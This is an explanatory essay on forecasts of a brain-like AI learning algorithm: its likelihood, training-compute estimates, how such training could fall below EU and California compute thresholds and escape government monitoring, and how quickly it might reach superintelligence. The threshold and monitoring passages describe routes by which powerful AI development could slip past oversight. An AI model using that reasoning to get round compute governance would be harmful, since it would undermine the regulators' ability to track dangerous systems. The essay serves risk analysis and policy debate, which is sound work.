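Verses, a company that builds on a theory of the brain by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, published a system called AXIOM in 2025. It learned to play simple arcade-style games within 10,000 moves, a tenth of what the Atari 100k test allows, and did better than a version of Dreamer. Like Tsividis and colleagues, its designers built in the idea that a scene consists of separate objects that move and collide. They also designed the games themselves.

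Another approach is to have a computer search for the algorithm. Oh and colleagues (2025), a DeepMind team that included Silver, had many agents play games while a separate network repeatedly adjusted the agents' learning rule to raise their scores. The resulting rule did better on 57 Atari games than rules designed by people, and it also worked well on games not used in the search. The search took a lot of computation and aimed for high scores, not specifically for learning from little data. But it shows that researchers can automate part of inventing learning rules, so the number of people looking may matter less in future.

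None of these groups has publicly shown a system that learns a broad range of subjects from as little data as a person. That is weak evidence against the groups that are only a year or two old, but stronger evidence against the older ones. Byrnes himself says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. He doesn't expect the large companies to be decisive. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says the bottleneck is the work of researchers who experiment with small models and publish their code and papers openly.

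### Whether computers were too slow

One explanation for the long failure is that nobody could afford the experiments. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that the computation of a human lifetime is perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP and would cost roughly $200,000. A chip that sustains 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 100,000 hours to do this, so the estimate works out to about $2 an hour. The commenter expected the cost to fall to around $30,000 within five years.

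OpenAI used about the same amount of computation to train GPT-3 in 2020, when only a few companies could do so. Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, some 600,000 times fewer. If a brain-like learner has to process a lifetime's worth of experience before it does anything impressive, hardly anyone could have tested one before 2020, and ordinary research groups are only now becoming able to try many versions. On this view, 70 years of failure are weak evidence against such a learner, because the serious search has barely begun.

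This explanation doesn't fit Byrnes's view very well, because he thinks the algorithm needs much less computation. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is 2 × 10²² operations, which Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012, could have done in about two weeks. If he is right, the richest governments and companies have had enough computing power for more than a decade, and ordinary laboratories have had enough for several years. He therefore has to rely more on the difficulty of the idea to explain why nobody has succeeded. He could add that researchers need hundreds of failed attempts before one works, and that nobody would have given them Titan for those.

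Another commenter doubts that one lifetime is the right benchmark, because evolution had far more data than that. If reproducing evolution's work takes a comparable amount of computation, it will be a long time before anyone can run the search. The first commenter gives this some weight, but less than the lifetime estimate, because evolution seems so wasteful.

### Putting odds on a discovery

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough starting point when all we know is how long people have tried and failed. After *n* years without success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is

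*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI has been a research field for 70 years, since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The rule therefore gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12 percent, of success in the next ten years. It starts from the odd assumption that researchers had an even chance of success in the first year, but changing that chance to one in eleven only lowers the result to 11 percent.

Whether we count years or research matters much more. If researchers do as much work in the next ten years as in the past 70, the chance is 70/141, or about 50 percent. That would happen if research effort doubled every ten years, which takes growth of about 7 percent a year, because each decade would then contain as much research as all the earlier ones together. The number of AI publications grew faster than that between 2013 and 2023. But most of this work improved or applied existing methods, and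 we don't know how fast the relevant kind of research is growing.

The estimate depends just as much on the starting date. Alexander counts from the beginning of LLMs, nine years ago, because he is asking when the next equally important idea will arrive. With nine years, Laplace's formula gives a 50 percent chance of such an idea within ten years, assuming no growth in research. But that idea could be quite different from a cheap, data-efficient learner.

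All these numbers apply only if such an algorithm exists. Someone who thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that it does should reduce the 50 percent to about 30. They should also lower the 60 percent a little for each year that well-funded research fails to find one, since failure is more likely if none exists.

In June 2025, Byrnes guessed "probably 5 to 25 years". If we measure time by the amount of research done, and assume that research doubles every decade, Laplace's rule gives about a 29 percent chance within five years and 82 percent within 25. His range is therefore reasonable for someone who is already confident that the algorithm exists. If we count only years, the rule gives 26 percent within 25 years, and his guess looks early. He argues against a long wait because AI can change quickly. LLMs went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though companies had to build huge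 data centres and train many specialists, and he thinks the next method will need neither. His only argument against a short wait is his impression of how far researchers have got.

Some readers of his post expect a longer wait. One says that if LLMs don't lead to AGI, there is no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. The commenter who estimated the cost of a lifetime's computation replies that cheap computing is a reason to expect one. If progress with LLMs fizzled out, he would put the chance of AGI over the next decade at around 20 percent, depending on how it fizzled out. This estimate covers every route to AGI, so his estimate for a simple brain-like algorithm would have to be lower.

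## How much compute a brain-like learner would need

Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, which implies a total of about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A good gaming card does roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second. An H100, a common data-centre chip, does about 10¹⁵, though training typically runs at perhaps 40 percent of that speed.

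- One gaming card at full speed: 2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or just over six years
- Ten H100s at 40 percent: 2 × 10²² ÷ (10 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about two months

Byrnes gives shorter times. He says one card might take "many months", and he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. But ten H100s would do only about a quarter of the 2 × 10²² operations in that time. A gaming card can reach nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second on low-precision arithmetic. If the new algorithm suits that kind of arithmetic, the six years would fall to about eight months. These mismatches are small compared with the other uncertainties.

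Byrnes doesn't defend the guess there but refers readers to an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Most of that post is about running an AI, which takes far less computation than training one. He gives a 75 percent chance that a gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card, could run an AI as good at science as John von Neumann, at human speed. But his estimate is for three years after people learn how to build such an AI, and the first one could need much more computation.

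### Counting the brain's operations

Byrnes starts from a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of making the estimate. The one he trusts most counts the signals that pass through synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal:

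- Low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second
- High end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

Byrnes uses the same method but takes 10¹⁴ synapses and one operation per signal, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He thinks the figure of 10¹⁵ synapses comes from an unexplained number in a talk and from too much rounding up. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, estimates about 20 trillion synaptic operations per second for each of the brain's 20 watts, or 4 × 10¹⁴ in all. (The paper prints a count of 500 billion synapses, which would give a thousandth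 of that, so it presumably means 500 trillion.)

Much higher estimates usually count something other than signals. A computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's post multiplied 68 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates per second to get 6.8 × 10¹⁶, although most connections carry a signal less than once a second. The researcher known as Davidad allows 1,000 operations per synapse per second, which comes to 10¹⁷. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ for a human-level AI five years after the first one is built. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of a synapse's activity a computer has to reproduce, and nobody can settle that without knowing what the cortex computes.

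### Biological detail that may do no computing

Byrnes thinks even 10¹⁴ is very conservative. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes far longer and gives the same answer. He argues that a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could likewise write it directly for a chip, without simulating nerve cells. He would cut the estimate by a factor of perhaps 100 for this reason, though he says he is "stating this without justification".

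He later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer who tried to emulate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast. Less accurate emulators had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, so giving up perfect accuracy reduced the clock speed needed by a factor of about 120.

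But Byrnes may be counting part of this saving twice. One operation per signal already leaves out nearly all the chemistry and electricity of a synapse, so it is closer to the rough imitation than to the perfect one. Saving another factor of 100 would require groups of nerve cells that do one simple job together. Byrnes suggests that a minicolumn, a cluster of about 100 closely connected cells in the cortex, might be a single unit in the algorithm, but he adds that nobody really knows. Also, the programmers of the rough imitations could check their work by playing the games, whereas neuroscientists can't yet tell which details of the cortex can be left out.

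Chess gives a better reason to expect that a machine could do with less compute than the brain uses. Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a program with a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play far better than any person. Byrnes puts such a network at under 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has around a billion synapses. People didn't evolve to do science any more than to play chess, so a machine built for science might also need much less compute than a human brain. However, a scientist has to know far more about the world than a chess program, which only has to handle a few fixed rules.

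Byrnes also checks his figure against GPT-3. He supposes that a tenth of the cortex does roughly what GPT-3 does and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, which gives 3 × 10¹² operations per thought. Running a token forwards and backwards through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, so GPT-3 looks ten times as efficient. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, puts the GPT-3 figure at nearly 10¹² and considers the two about equal, given the uncertainty. Equating a token with a thought is arbitrary, but nothing in the comparison suggests that a chip needs thousands of times as many operations as the brain for similar work.

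### One lifetime of learning

Someone who has lived 10⁹ seconds is about 32 years old. Multiplying the brain's speed by that time gives the lifetime estimate, the computation a machine would need to learn as a person does, if it had the brain's algorithm:

| Brain's speed, in FLOP per second | Operations in 10⁹ seconds | Time on one gaming card | Time on ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² (Byrnes, after the cut of 100) | 10²¹ | 4 months | 3 days |
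| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 10²² | 3 years | 1 month |
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes, before the cut) | 10²³ | 32 years | 10 months |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's middle figure) | 10²⁴ | 320 years | 8 years |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 10²⁶ | 32,000 years | 800 years |

Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² operations assumes a brain that does 2 × 10¹³ per second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. It is therefore optimistic but not absurd, and it doesn't depend on the extra factor of 100. At Carlsmith's middle figure, the total rises to 10²⁴ operations. A gaming card would be far too slow for that, but it is a twentieth of what GPT-4 took and would cost about $1.4 million at $2 an hour per H100. A start-up could afford that, so superintelligence could still come from a small group even if Byrnes is wrong about the card.

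This estimate depends on the new algorithm needing only one lifetime of experience. Byrnes calculates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. He contrasts this with the writer Holden Karnofsky's ratio for AI, which is several hundred million and was apparently extrapolated from LLMs. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference beyond "different algorithms are different". At Karnofsky's ratio, training an AI that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take around 10³⁰ operations.

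Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI's economic effects, has suggested that human brains get less training than is ideal for their size because our ancestors didn't live long enough. By the Chinchilla scaling law, a network as large as the brain should ideally learn for millions of years. Byrnes accepts only part of this argument, because he doubts that the scaling law applies to the cortex. Either way, people show that a few decades are enough to reach human level with the brain's algorithm, but a different algorithm that researchers find first might need longer.

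Cannell estimates that the language areas of the brain do about 10²² operations over a lifetime, while GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ to train. By this estimate, the language areas use about 30 times less computation, a much smaller saving than the one in data. He thinks the brain probably gives up some efficiency in computation to learn from less data.

Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. She compared the lifetime estimate, about 10²⁴ operations, with an estimate for the whole of evolution. If all the nervous systems on Earth together did 10²⁵ operations per second for a billion years (3 × 10¹⁶ seconds), they did about 3 × 10⁴¹ in total. She gave the lifetime estimate 5 percent of the weight and the evolution estimate 10 percent. Most of the rest went to estimates in between, which assumed a network with roughly the brain's computing power and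 as much training as artificial networks seem to need.

The two figures differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁷ because the lifetime figure is the compute needed to train one learner whose design is already known, while the evolution figure is the compute needed to find that design by trying out animals. Researchers won't have to repeat evolution's search, but they will need more than one attempt. A thousand full-length attempts at Carlsmith's middle figure would take 10²⁷ operations, as much as training GPT-4 fifty times. Byrnes expects a small team to settle the remaining details with some trial and error, and much of that work could use small models. But if important abilities appear only after full-length training, the search will take far more compute than the final training run.

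### What a graphics card can hold

Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough. He mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its connection strengths. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

At one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses need 100 terabytes of memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so holding them would take more than 4,000 cards. The engineer who counted 68 billion nerve cells estimates 68 terabytes and thinks that would take about 960 data-centre chips, which would cost perhaps $50 million including the rest of the equipment.

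Byrnes replies that the brain has many more synapses than it has things to remember. He reasons as follows:

1. GPT-3 would fit into about 100 gigabytes after compression.
2. It knows perhaps 100 times as much as any one person about the subjects it covers, so a person's share is about 1 gigabyte.
3. About a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes.

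As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 gigabytes. That is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes finds this plausible because synapses do calculations as well as store information, so the brain may need a thousand synapses to use one fact in a thousand places.

In 2024, Byrnes raised the figure to as much as 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his conclusion, but 100 gigabytes would no longer fit on the card he named.

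Training makes the problem worse. In the same correction, Byrnes accepts that a learner needs much more capacity than its finished knowledge takes up. He pictures a cortex that keeps track of a huge number of unlikely ideas, in case evidence for one of them builds up. Developers could discard these ideas and compress the rest, as they already do when they train a small model to imitate a large one, but only after training from scratch. The usual training method for LLMs also stores about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 24-gigabyte card can train a network of only about 1.5 billion parameters without memory-saving techniques. This limit is a stronger objection to using a single card than the number of operations is, because running the card for longer doesn't help if the network doesn't fit.

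### Moving the data

Even when a network fits in a chip's memory, the chip has to fetch the weights before it can use them. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell considers whether the brain is already a highly efficient computer, and in his comments on Byrnes's post he argues that graphics cards are badly suited to imitating it. An RTX 4090 can do 10¹⁴ operations in the time it takes to fetch 10¹² bytes. If each operation needs a new one-byte weight, the card sits idle 99 percent of the time, and it would take 100 cards to match the brain. A synapse avoids this delay because it stores its weight where it uses it.

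The brain's network is also sparse, with each cell connected to only a few others. Graphics cards work best on full tables of numbers, so in simulating this network they would do much of their arithmetic on zeros that stand for missing connections. Cannell estimates that this raises the requirement to about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or a thousand cards. He adds that compressing the brain's knowledge into 10 gigabytes would not solve the problem, because a compact network has to use nearly all its weights for every answer, while a large, sparse one can use only the relevant ones.

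Byrnes answers that an RTX 4090 could read all 10 gigabytes a hundred times per second, which should be enough for thinking at human speed. A store of 100 gigabytes would not fit in its memory, and if it did, the card could read it only ten times per second. He also doubts that people search their whole memory for every thought. Someone may not connect a painting with an old drawing until a friend mentions the link, which suggests that most memories stay inactive until something prompts them. On compactness, he replies that GPT-3 is a compact network and, by his count, already needs no more operations than the brain for similar work.

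Companies that run LLMs reduce the problem by answering many users at once, so they can fetch each weight once for all of them. A single AI on one card can't do this, but training could do something similar if many copies shared their weights and learned from different experiences in parallel. Byrnes expects developers to do that. So if the new algorithm lets copies combine what they learn, moving data is a more serious obstacle to running one AI at home than to training one on a cluster.

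### Replay and planning

Knoche thinks that training an AGI would probably take more than a thousand times the computation that the best consumer graphics card can do, because replay and planning add so much computation. He doesn't say how long the card would run. In a year it would do about 3 × 10²¹ operations, and a thousand times that is 3 × 10²⁴, roughly a seventh of the computation used to train GPT-4.

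The lifetime estimate already includes whatever replay and planning the brain does, because it counts every signal, whether the person is looking at something, imagining it or asleep. So Knoche's objection holds only if the machine needs more replay and planning than a person does. Agents such as EfficientZero V2, which takes thousands of imagined steps for each real one, suggest that today's methods do need more. But Byrnes's figure is an estimate for an algorithm nobody has found yet, and today's agents are weak evidence of how much that algorithm would need.

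The first doubt he lists about his own view is a related one, that researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, reach human level anyway by using much bigger computers, and still not have found the principle a few years later.

### Laws that start at a compute threshold

Lawmakers have used training computation as a rough sign of how dangerous a model might be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives its developer extra duties to test the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with over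 $500 million in annual revenue.

Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² is 500 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 5,000 times below California's. Carlsmith's middle figure leads to 10²⁴, which is still only a tenth of the EU threshold, and even a thousand years of computation on a gaming card would stay below it. A brain-like learner could therefore need far more compute than Byrnes expects and still fall below both thresholds. The Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but officials would first have to know that the model existed.

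If training takes 10²⁴ operations, lawmakers could set a lower threshold. Finishing in a month would take about 950 H100s, and governments could plausibly track clusters that large. If training takes only 2 × 10²² operations, about 20 H100s would be enough, and far too many companies and universities own that many for governments to track. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could then train a superintelligence, and he thinks monitoring giant data centres would help only a little. Knoche, whose estimate is higher, expects limits on computation to remain useful for controlling training, but he is much less sure whether they would work for running a finished model.

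Existing thresholds might still apply to the earliest versions. The first commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thinks an early brain-like system could need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime. At Carlsmith's middle figure, that would be 10²⁷ operations, well above both thresholds. Regulators would then hear about the new method while only large companies could use it, and would have time to decide what to do before others reduced the computation it needs. Byrnes expects researchers to remove most of the wasted computation while the method still looks unimportant, in which case nobody would ever need to train such a large version.

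He thinks that even if training took a lot of compute, this would give only limited protection, because the weights would eventually leak and people could then modify the AI with far less compute than training took. One reader replies that restrictions on training could still delay the first such AI for a long time, until better chips and software made it possible to train one in secret.

The remaining option would be to restrict the research itself, but Byrnes considers this so unlikely that he calls discussing it a waste of time. He notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm. The algorithm spread anyway, and courts later ruled the restrictions unconstitutional.

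## From human-level learning to superintelligence

A single machine that learned as well as a person would be about as useful as one additional clever person. The same algorithm would have to become much better than any person to reach superintelligence, and Byrnes expects that to happen almost immediately.

### Room above human level

The possible improvements Byrnes lists in *Foom & Doom 1* include more neurons, higher speed, copies that share what they learn, stronger motivation, more of whatever sets geniuses apart, and communication much faster than talking.

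The evidence about neurons comes from people, who tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests if they have larger brains. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, extends this pattern to machines in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025). He measures ability in standard deviations (SDs), which describe how much people vary. Someone one SD above average does better than 84 percent of people, and someone two SDs above does better than 98 percent. An increase of one SD in brain volume is about 12 percent and goes with an increase of about 0.3 SDs in IQ. Twenty increases of 12 percent make a brain nearly ten times as large, so if the pattern continued, a tenfold increase would add about 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs, a level that about one person in a billion reaches.

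Greenblatt doesn't fully trust this figure. Some genes may increase brain size and test scores separately, and ageing lowers both. The calculation also extrapolates from fairly small differences between people to a tenfold difference. Pilot whales have more cortical neurons than humans, so more neurons aren't enough by themselves.

Speed is easier to predict. For AIs that can fully automate AI research, Greenblatt guesses a speedup of 3x from working around the clock, 5x from thinking faster, 2x from better coordination, and 2x from adjusting how much computation each task gets. These multiply to 60, which he rounds down to 50. Only the factor of 5 comes from faster thinking, and it may not apply to a brain-like system, whose speed could depend on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory. Byrnes allows a couple of weeks for training. Fitting twenty years of growing up into two weeks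 would be about 520 times human speed, and he expects much of this speedup to come from copies learning in parallel.

Byrnes also proposes replacing the human taste for status and gossip with an interest in ideas and in getting things done. Developers choose the rewards, so they could try this, but simple versions of curiosity can backfire. Burda and colleagues (2018) rewarded an agent for reaching situations it couldn't predict. When they put a television showing random pictures in its maze, the agent took much longer to find its goal, because it could never learn to predict the pictures.

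Copying is the surest advantage, because any program can be copied. In Greenblatt's example, 20,000 copies running at 50 times human speed do as much work as a million researchers. But the copies would share blind spots, so they might all overlook the same mistake. Developers already merge what copies learn when they train LLMs. Thousands of chips start with identical weights, process different text, and average their corrections after every step. Adding copies helps less and less once the average correction is accurate. Copies that learn separately for months are harder to merge, because each may store the same idea in a different place, and averaging their weights can then ruin both versions.

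Chess shows how much room there can be above the best people. The highest human rating on record is 2,882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), while the best program in July 2020 had 3,558. These are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference *d* between two players. The weaker player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

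For a rating difference of 676, that is about 2 percent, though this is approximate because the two ratings come from separate lists. Other tasks leave less room to improve on human performance. Noughts and crosses leaves none, because anyone can learn to play it perfectly. Greenblatt thinks AI research leaves plenty of room, because the best researchers at a company get much more done than typical ones, but he is unsure how far this pattern continues beyond the human range.

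### Zero to thirty person-years

Greenblatt and Byrnes agree that AI could become much more capable than humans, but they disagree about how long that would take. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive version of the new AI to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over zero to two calendar years. He counts a version as impressive if it can help with AI research, open up a large new market, or at least seem visibly intelligent. He contrasts his guess with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which LLMs take over AI research and the same progress takes millions of person-years.

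The resulting AI would not know everything. Byrnes compares it to a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. They might be unable to answer a question about cryptocurrency because it never came up in their training. But after a day of reading about it and trying out the code, equivalent to months or years of study at their speed, they would know more than any human expert.

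Most people who expect a fast takeoff rely on AIs improving themselves. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the speed of the process as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. People who expect LLMs to take off think recalcitrance is high and rising, but they expect AI researchers to increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has found the right algorithm, so a small, steady effort would be enough. Self-improvement might then shorten the end of an already short period.

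He expects low recalcitrance because of how such a machine would learn. Pretraining gives an LLM a great deal of human knowledge to imitate, so it becomes useful long before it can do everything people do. A brain-like learner would have to work out language, reasoning and other abilities largely for itself, as a child does, and it would be useless until it had most of them. He therefore expects that by the time such a learner impresses anyone, its developers will have overcome every serious obstacle to superintelligence.

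The gap is also small partly because Byrnes starts measuring when people notice the new kind of AI. The better LLMs become, the longer it will go unnoticed. Without LLMs, people would notice the same system earlier and have longer to prepare, even if it improved at the same rate.

Byrnes thinks superintelligence may therefore arrive before anyone has used the new AI for ordinary work. Training would cost too little for its developers to need early revenue, and their engineers would have so many easy improvements to make that preparing a product would waste time. In the extreme case, a single training run could take the system from useless to superintelligent within about a week. A group with a secret algorithm and a large lead could choose to go slower and test each step, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

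### A fast climb in Go

Byrnes's example of this is AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but very little more to go far beyond it. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, was the first to learn Go without any human games. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. After 36 hours, it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. DeepMind (2017) reported that after 40 days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie.

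AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. Its network looks at a position and gives a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, *v*. A search then looks ahead from the most promising moves and produces better probabilities, **π**. After the game ends with result *z* (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

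(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small penalty for large weights. This makes the network better at predicting who will win and which moves the search will prefer. The next search starts from a better network and finds better moves still. No human move appears in the formula, so the program has no reason to slow down when it reaches human level.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. It overtook the best shogi program in under two hours and the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol in eight. These times are short mainly because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. One such chip would have needed more than two years to generate the chess games from those four hours. AlphaZero also needs a lot of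 data. A person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games.

To correct for the number of chips, Greenblatt compares skill with computation. He reads from AlphaGo Zero's training curve that it rose from about 2,400 points, roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player, to 4,000, somewhat above the best, between hours 15 and 40. He counts this as about 1.9 SDs among serious players:

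1.9 / log₁₀(40/15) ≈ 4.5 SDs for every tenfold increase in computation

He lowers this to between 2 and 4 SDs. The final, larger version seems to have needed more computation to reach the same ratings, and a curve from a single run can make progress look too fast. From a skilled player, 2 SDs above the median, to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5 SDs, he estimates that a program needs 30 to 300 times as much computation. (His rates strictly give 24 to 560 times, but the inputs are rough.)

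Outside board games, he expects slower returns once AIs match the best people, at about 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase in computation. He bases this estimate mostly on LLMs. For example, GPT-4 scored about 1 SD higher than GPT-3.5 on exams that people also take, and he thinks it had the equivalent of 10 to 30 times as much computation. At 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase, the same gain would need about 38,000 times as much computation.

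The cost of a brain-like learner depends heavily on these rates. The table assumes that one lifetime's computation is enough for the learner to match a skilled human, and that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of full speed. It shows the cost for two estimates of a lifetime's computation, Byrnes's guess and one calculated from Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain.

| Gain per tenfold computation | Computation needed to become strongly superhuman | Cost if a lifetime takes 2 × 10²² operations (Byrnes) | Cost if a lifetime takes 10²⁴ operations (Carlsmith) |
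|---|---|---|---|
| 4 SDs | 24 times a lifetime's | $700,000 | $33 million |
| 2 SDs | 560 times | $16 million | $780 million |
| 1.2 SDs | 38,000 times | $1.1 billion | $53 billion |

A start-up could afford the top row, and only the largest companies could consider the bottom right. Byrnes would object to the last row, since it comes from what he thinks is the wrong kind of AI. Go is also a poor guide to a general learner, because its rules never change, every game has a clear result, and practice games require only computation. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and that one trained on chess can't play Go well. A machine that had to improve in each subject separately, as AlphaZero did in each game, would take far longer to become superintelligent.

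### Decades in chess

Computers as a whole took much longer to cross the human range. In chess, AI Impacts counts 49 years, from a program at about beginner level in 1957 to Rybka in 2006, the first with a higher rating than any human, though the early ratings come from graphs with no stated source. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match didn't prove that it was the stronger player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that Go programs were already better than beginners by 1987 and reached the top in 2017, so the crossing took more than 30 years. The time varies a lot for other tasks. According to AI Impacts (2020), StarCraft took about 20 years from beginner to high professional level, while image classification took only three from untrained to trained human level.

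Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* cite this record as evidence that the range of human ability is large. But most of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from training, which a machine that learns like a person would get anyway. People who have trained equally hard differ much less.

Those decades also include time spent waiting for better computers. The leading program in 1984 was rated 1,631 on a 4-megahertz processor, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and the one that passed human level by 2005 ran at 1,200 megahertz. They include the search for better methods as well, which Byrnes counts as work done before the new AI becomes impressive. So the chess record is good evidence that AI research can be slow, but weaker evidence about how fast a system improves once someone finds the right method.

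The AlphaGo project is a better comparison for that. AlphaGo first beat a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015, when its rating was about 3,100 on DeepMind's scale. Two years later, AlphaGo Zero's rating was above 5,000. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), the paper on AlphaGo Zero, has 17 authors. If all of them had worked on it full time for those two years, that would be 34 person-years, close to the top of Byrnes's range in both people and time. Others at DeepMind surely helped, and the team could use Google's computers. Still, the project shows that a team of this size can go from a first impressive result to far above human level in two years, at least in a board game.

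### Weaker versions first

Greenblatt expects more gradual progress even if LLMs turn out to be the wrong approach. He thinks early, inefficient versions of a better approach, combined with LLMs and human data, would already be useful and would continue current trends.

Gradualists say that companies would use speed, copies and larger networks early on, to make up for whatever the new AI still lacked. Byrnes grants that this could be true of any one of these, but argues that if all of them are easy to add, nothing is left to slow the process down. In his view, someone who expects a slow takeoff has to name something that would let the new AI be impressive but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of anything that would.

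Greenblatt suggests that inefficiency could slow progress. If an early version needed 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, making it as efficient as the brain would take a good deal of research, and until then companies could improve the AI only as fast as they could add chips. Byrnes thinks researchers would fix this inefficiency before the AI was of any use, since it makes more sense to spend a few months speeding up the algorithm than to wait a year for a training run.

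Go gives some idea of how fast efficiency can improve. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Jang (2026) says that by 2020 the open-source project KataGo had cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. That was about three years after AlphaGo Zero. At the same pace, a factor of 1,000 would take between five and six years. Measured in calendar time, this pace supports Greenblatt. But KataGo was mainly the work of one programmer, David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, so the improvement took few person-years, as Byrnes would expect. Several teams working at once might have been faster, though only up to a point, because some improvements build on earlier ones.

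Greenblatt's scenario also needs someone to pay for the wasteful version. At Carlsmith's middle figure, a thousand lifetimes of computation would cost about $1.4 billion. Companies spend that much on LLMs because results from small models followed a steady trend, which let them predict the gains from larger ones. If small versions of the new AI show a similar trend, investors will probably pay, and the world will have some warning. If the system does nothing useful until the last essential part is in place, as Byrnes expects, investors will have no such trend to rely on.

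They also disagree about adding imitation. Byrnes imagines a device in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say whenever the same situation comes up. Without it, she might notice that she didn't understand Bob, ask him what he meant, and learn something. Byrnes thinks the device would hinder her learning, and that an AI that imitated people this way would do no better than an LLM. But he agrees that predicting what Bob would say helps.

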